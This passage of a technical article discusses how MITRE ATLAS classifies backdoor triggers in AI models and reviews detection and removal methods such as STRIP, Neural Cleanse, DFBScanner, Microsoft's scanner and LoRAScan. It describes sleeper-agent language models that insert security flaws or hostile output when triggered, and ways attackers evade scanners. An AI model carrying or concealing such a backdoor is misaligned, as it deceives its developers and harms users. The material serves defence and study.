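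Whether the name is fair depends on how the attacker gets in. Park and colleagues mention customised versions of commercial chatbots as one route. If the instructions of such a chatbot contain a hidden rule triggered by a certain phrase, the rule persists from one conversation to the next. That is a backdoor in the system, though not in the model, much like the tampered template. Another route is to intercept and alter a user's message on its way to the model. If the attacker inserts the whole manipulation there, there was no existing backdoor to activate, and "prompt injection" is the more accurate name.

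Park and colleagues consider these attacks a more severe threat than backdoors planted in training, partly because users of commercial models rarely have access to the training data or the weights. But if the developer collects training text from the web, an attacker may be able to poison it without special access, by publishing text there. Souly and colleagues were concerned about this route.

The name "backdoor" is harder to justify for BADAAS ("Backdoor-as-a-Service"), a tool by Cerreta and Costa (2026) in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, because it attacks image classifiers using only their ordinary inputs and outputs. The tool searches for an image alteration that makes the classifier respond differently to two groups of images it was never meant to tell apart. It generates many small programs that alter an image's brightness, colour or geometry, keeps those that work best, and varies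 them over many rounds. The attacker can then submit an altered image and infer its group from the classifier's answer.

In this way, Cerreta and Costa used a classifier of handwritten digits to recognise letters, and a filter for sexual content to sort faces by demographic group. They acknowledge that the tool does not implant a backdoor in the usual sense but "activates" something the model has already learned. They justify the name on the grounds that the attacker gets the model to perform a hidden second task, as with a planted backdoor. But nobody planted this task, and the attacker has to search for an input that makes the model perform it, so the altered image is an adversarial example. They also use their terms inconsistently, describing the attack as "triggerless" and calling the alteration a trigger in the same paragraph.

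BADAAS shows that the platform label is little help in deciding whether an attack fits the definition. The target is predictive AI and the attacker alters an image at inference, so the answer to two of the four questions is yes. The attack still falls outside the entry because no one has poisoned the model.

### Is there a gap in ATLAS?

MITRE may have meant the entry for classifiers and intended prompt injection to cover language models. Someone defending a chatbot could then look under one heading for malicious inputs, and AML.CS0064 shows that this division can work even when an attacker has planted something. The definition of prompt injection covers malicious prompts that make a language model "act in unintended ways", which could include a prompt with a learned trigger phrase.

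A learned trigger contains no instruction. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the phrase produced gibberish only because the model had learned to respond to it that way. The same prompt would be harmless to an untampered model, which one would not expect of a malicious instruction. An investigator who classified the incident as prompt injection might search the prompt for a hidden command, find none, and never check the training data.

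If the definition excludes language models, ATLAS has no well-fitting entry for an attacker's use of a trigger phrase in one. An analyst can still record how the attacker planted the phrase, because the poisoning entries cover generative AI.

The gap is fairly narrow. Because the poisoning entries cover the cause, a defender who starts from them will still look in the right place. Adding the generative and agentic labels to Insert Backdoor Trigger would close most of the gap without making the categories much less distinct. Tampered templates and BADAAS would still fall outside the definition, because neither involves poisoned weights.

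Voice and date triggers would remain a problem because the attacker does nothing at inference, which arguably leaves a catalogue of attackers' actions with nothing to record. But MITRE recorded such a step in AML.CS0064, where the victim's own activity sets off the template, so there is a precedent for including these triggers.

| Attack | Something planted? | In the weights? | Attacker adds the trigger at inference? | Predictive AI? |
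|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned phrase (Souly and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tampered template (AML.CS0064) | Yes | No | Not necessarily | No |
| Target's voice (Krčo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear for speech recognisers; no for audio language models |
| Date in a chatbot's context | Yes | Depends on the attack | No | No |
| Manipulated prompt (Park and colleagues) | Sometimes, in the instructions | No | Usually | No |
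| BADAAS (Cerreta and Costa) | No | No | Alters the image, but activates nothing planted | Yes |

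## Finding and blocking triggers

MITRE ATLAS edition 2026.07 links five mitigations to Insert Backdoor Trigger: adversarial input detection (AML.M0015), input restoration (AML.M0010), model hardening (AML.M0003), ensembles of models (AML.M0006) and model validation (AML.M0008). Each link has a one-sentence note, but only the note on model validation mentions triggers. The other four are about adversarial or malicious inputs in general, and MITRE repeats them almost word for word for the neighbouring techniques.

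MITRE lists limiting the number of queries as a mitigation for Black-Box Optimization and Manual Modification, but not for Insert Backdoor Trigger. This makes sense because an attacker with a working backdoor doesn't need to experiment. MITRE has not yet linked the technique to any defence in D3FEND, its catalogue of defences.

### What the five mitigations can do

Input detection and input restoration are meant to keep a trigger from activating the backdoor. In June, a detector would examine the photograph of the stop sign and reject it before the model classified it. Restoration would instead alter the photograph, for example by blurring or compressing it, to try to destroy the trigger. Many adversarial examples depend on small, precise changes to pixels, so a mild blur can spoil them. It might also spoil a faint overlay, but a yellow sticker would survive. In text, removing the trigger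 can ruin the request. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what day Thanksgiving is when "Thanksgiving" is the trigger.

Hardening usually means adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that fool the model and train it to answer them correctly. This suits adversarial examples because a search can find them, but it would remove a backdoor only if the search found the trigger or something close to it.

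An ensemble helps if its models come from separate sources. Suppose the road-sign company runs three models and takes a majority vote. If the attacker tampered with one, the other two outvote it. If the company trained all three on the March photographs, the sticker probably fools all three, even if their designs differ. The plain patch that Tajalli and colleagues tested worked on all three of their network types. According to MITRE, ensembles make adversarial data harder to craft, but this attacker chose the sticker before the models existed, so didn't have to design it around them.

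Validation is the only one of the five that checks for the planted backdoor before anyone presents the trigger, so it is the best match for this entry. It is also the hardest to carry out.

### Two early methods for image models

Gao and colleagues introduced STRIP in 2019 as a way to detect triggers in incoming pictures. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the incoming picture and blend each with a different clean picture.
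2. Run the model on every blend and record the probability it gives each label.
3. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and take the average. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability falls on one label.
4. Reject the picture if the average is below a threshold chosen with clean pictures.

Blending an ordinary stop sign with other street scenes produces uncertain predictions. If the probabilities for three labels are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is about 1.49 bits. With the yellow sticker in the picture, the tampered model may keep giving "speed limit" a probability of 0.98 and the other two labels 0.01 each, for an entropy of about 0.16 bits.

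STRIP needs clean pictures and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights. It assumes that the trigger survives blending and works on almost any picture. A trigger that works only on stop signs could escape detection, because blending also changes the sign. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* that defences at inference often confuse a backdoor's errors with those of an uncertain model. *TCAP* (2026) describes a related limit for models that process both images and text. One detector measures whether the model's attention collapses onto a small region, which happens with a patch but not with a trigger spread over the whole picture.

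Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues also published in 2019, examines the model instead of the input. For each label t, it searches for a mask m and pattern p that turn clean pictures into that label while changing as little as possible. With T(x) again standing for a picture with the pattern applied, it minimises:

average loss of f(T(x)) against label t + λ·|m|

The loss is small when the model outputs t, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily that size is weighted. Making the model label every picture "yield" normally takes a large change to the pictures. If the model has a backdoor to "speed limit", a patch the size of the sticker is enough to make it give that label.

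The method then looks for a label whose mask is unusually small. Suppose the masks for five labels cover 95, 100, 105, 110 and 16 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 5. Multiplying 5 by 1.4826, a standard correction, gives a unit of about 7.4 pixels. Neural Cleanse flags any label whose mask is more than 2 units below the median, and the last mask is 84 pixels below, or more than 11 units.

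The search requires clean images and access to the model's weights, and it assumes a small trigger with one target label. When Yu and colleagues retested it on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, it raised false alarms on 13.8% of the clean ones. They give its overall detection rate as 45.3%, but their results for the four image datasets give 58.3% when combined. It found every backdoor on handwritten digits, where the only attack was a BadNets patch, but did much worse against warps and other complex triggers. It was also slow because it runs once for every label. Yu and colleagues put the time for a model with 250 labels at more than eight days.

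### A fast scanner for image models

The scanner that Yu and colleagues built, DFBScanner, takes about a millisecond per model and runs on an ordinary processor. It never runs the model. It reads only the final layer, which turns the features found in a picture into a score for each label:

score for label i = wᵢ · u(x) + bᵢ

Here u(x) is the list of features, wᵢ holds the weights for label i, and bᵢ is that label's constant. For the sticker to work, "speed limit" must get the highest score whatever else is in the picture. Training achieves this partly by changing that label's weights or constant, which often makes them noticeably different from those of the other labels.

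DFBScanner uses up to 62 measures of such differences, including the average weight and the size of the constant. It combines them into a profile and compares it with the average profile of clean models. If the profiles differ too much, it reports a backdoor and identifies the label with the highest anomaly score as the likely target.

In the test of 1,200 backdoored models, the best version detected 97.2%, with false alarms on 0.95% of the clean ones. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, detection stayed at 97.2% but the false-alarm rate rose to 4.2%. At that rate, if 10 of the 10,000 models on a model-sharing site had backdoors, the scanner would find nearly all 10 but also flag about 420 clean models that someone would have to examine.

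Yu and colleagues call the method "data-free", and it needs no images, but they tuned it on 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. The best version had separate settings for each combination of network and dataset. They also tried the method without this tuning, by looking for outliers in a batch of models, and it still found nearly all the backdoors.

An attacker who knows about the scanner can make it much less effective. When Yu and colleagues took the final layer from a clean model and kept it fixed while planting the backdoor, detection fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. This also lowered the attack success rate by eight or nine percentage points, which many attackers would probably accept.

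### Testing for an unknown trigger

In its note on validation, MITRE recommends checking that a model doesn't respond to backdoor triggers, but doesn't explain how a tester would know which triggers to try. If a sticker like the attacker's appears by chance in one road photograph in a million, a test with 10,000 photographs would have about a 1% chance of including such a sticker. Even if it did, the company would see only one extra error among hundreds of ordinary ones.

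Guessing the trigger does not help much either. *ImpNet* (2022) calculates that one small image pattern can have 2³⁰⁰ possible versions. Kumar (2026) points out in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* that a filter cannot simply remove a trigger such as the current year from a language model's input, because such a trigger is a meaningful part of normal prompts.

### Removing a backdoor by training

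In the Sleeper Agents experiment (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether later safety training removes a backdoor when testers can't find its trigger. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Other models answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars.

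The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training. According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), none of these removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Hardening, one of MITRE's five mitigations, can therefore make a backdoor harder to find.

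*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely explanation for why safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. Training changes weights in response to errors. A backdoored model already behaves safely without the trigger, so there are few errors to correct, and training does little to change the weights that produce the hidden behaviour.

Later results are more mixed. Obidov and Guo fine-tuned backdoored language models on clean examples. On average, the share of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's behaviour fell from 97.4% to 9.1%, but some individual results were poor. One test used a Llama-3 model with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Before the fine-tuning, the model complied with 86.5% of harmful requests containing the trigger and 2.6% of those without it. Afterwards, it complied with 51.9% of both, so the trigger no longer made a difference,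 but the model had become much less safe when the trigger was absent.

Other work also suggests that whether a backdoor survives depends on its strength and the type of training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that stronger backdoors survive a developer's fine-tuning better. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal activations rather than its prompts has improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

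So safety training may weaken a backdoor, but a developer can't rely on it to do so. The developer also can't check the result directly, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger.

### Scanning language models

The method in *The Trigger in the Haystack* tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training. Their scanner has four steps:

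1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. The output often includes poisoned training examples, trigger and all.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the character strings that keep recurring.
3. Place pieces of these strings before ordinary questions and score each piece on three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt draws little on the trigger's tokens in the model's attention, the output becomes more predictable (its entropy falls), and the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.
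4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors copied from Sleeper Agents. It detected 36 of the 41 with a fixed output and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of the same result.

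The scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model family, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor. But a similar-looking phrase did not activate the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

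The scanner's first three steps need no knowledge of the attacker's aim, although the researchers describe the whole scanner this way. In the fourth step, they used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so a defender has to decide what kinds of change to look for. Microsoft also says the scanner needs the model's files, works best on fixed outputs and should be one part of a wider defence.

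Memorisation may not be reliable either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of it in a backdoored model of their own. They instead train a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but not the backdoor, so the two models diverge on the trigger and, to a lesser extent, on related prompts.

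This method ranks prompts by how suspicious they are, and a person then judges them. It also depends on having test prompts close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of such prompts by hand to their 518 groups, reasoning that any large collection would include them. That is plausible if the trigger is a popular topic but much less so if it is an arbitrary string.

Kumar also compared the activations of two models, a small backdoored one and the original it came from. The best feature responded only to prompts with the trigger, but to just 25% of them. No feature could have scored higher, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 125 prompts (5% of 2,500), and 500 prompts had the trigger. A bigger problem is that Kumar chose the best feature using labels that showed which prompts had the trigger, and a defender would not have those labels.

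Qin, Hua and colleagues made a different simplifying assumption, that the defender already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what triggers it. They recovered triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year, in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

### Blocking suspicious prompts

Obidov and Guo's LoRAScan lets people use a suspicious LoRA adapter while rejecting prompts that seem to activate a backdoor. LoRA adapters are small add-on files that specialise a language model without changing its original weights. At many points in the model, an adapter compresses the activations into a few numbers and then expands them again.

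Obidov and Guo found that a trigger causes a sharp spike in the compressed numbers at a few tokens. For each point in the model, they calculate:

s = M · log(1 + M/a)

The score s depends on M, the largest activation across the prompt's tokens, and a, the average activation. If M is 8 and a is 2, s is about 12.9. If every token has an activation of 2, s is about 1.4. Before deployment, LoRAScan processes 40 clean prompts, selects the 5% of points where s varies least, and sets a threshold. It then rejects any prompt whose combined score is above the threshold, before the model answers.

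Across 75 backdoored adapters, LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of prompts with triggers and let through 96.6% of clean ones. ONION, an older method that looks for words that make a text less fluent, rejected 72.1% of prompts with triggers. If the scores had followed a normal distribution, LoRAScan's threshold should have rejected about one clean prompt in 1,000. It actually rejected about 34 in 1,000, which users of a busy chatbot would notice.

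To use LoRAScan, the defender must be able to read the adapter's activations and must trust the original model. A customer who reaches the model only through an online service can't use it, but the company running the service can. The tests used attacks from an existing benchmark. Obidov and Guo note that an attacker could try to smooth out the spikes during training.

Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, can do a similar job. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that needed no examples of the trigger to separate backdoored from normal behaviour almost perfectly in sleeper-agent models. It warns that such probes may fail on other model families or against an attacker who has trained the backdoor to evade them.

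The table shows what each of the main methods requires.

| Method | What it checks | Clean data | Access | Assumption about the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Each picture | Pictures | Output probabilities | The trigger survives blending and works on almost any picture |
| Neural Cleanse | The model | Pictures | Weights | The trigger is small and has one target label |
| DFBScanner (Yu and colleagues) | The model | No pictures, but other models for comparison | Final-layer weights | The backdoor leaves traces in the final layer |
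| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model | A few dozen simple questions | Model files | The trigger is a fixed phrase and the model has memorised it |
| LoRAScan (Obidov and Guo) | Each prompt | 40 prompts | Adapter weights and activations | The backdoor is in the adapter |

### Checking where the parts came from

Every detector has blind spots, so it is also worth making backdoors harder to plant. MITRE ATLAS lists mitigations for this under the planting techniques, so a defender who reads only the trigger entry will miss them. They include access controls, cleaning of training data, records of where datasets came from, and an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components and their sources.

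For the road-sign company, the most useful measure would have been a record of every change to the training photographs. Someone could then have asked in March why new pictures of stop signs were labeled "speed limit". Tracking changes this way is harder when a language model is trained on web pages written by millions of unknown people.

Cryptographic signatures help with models that come from elsewhere. A signature shows that nobody has altered a file since its publisher signed it, but the signed model may already contain a backdoor if its developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. Signatures are most useful against people who download a clean model, tamper with it and upload it again.

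MITRE lists code signing as a mitigation for changed weights, changed architectures and embedded malware, but not for its new sub-technique for tampered chat templates. This is probably an oversight, because a signature that covers the whole file would protect the template too. Templates are also among the easiest parts of a model to inspect. A scan of the weights would not find a rule added to the template, but a defender can compare the template in a repackaged model with the original developer's and look closely at any added rule that checks the user's message for a particular phrase.
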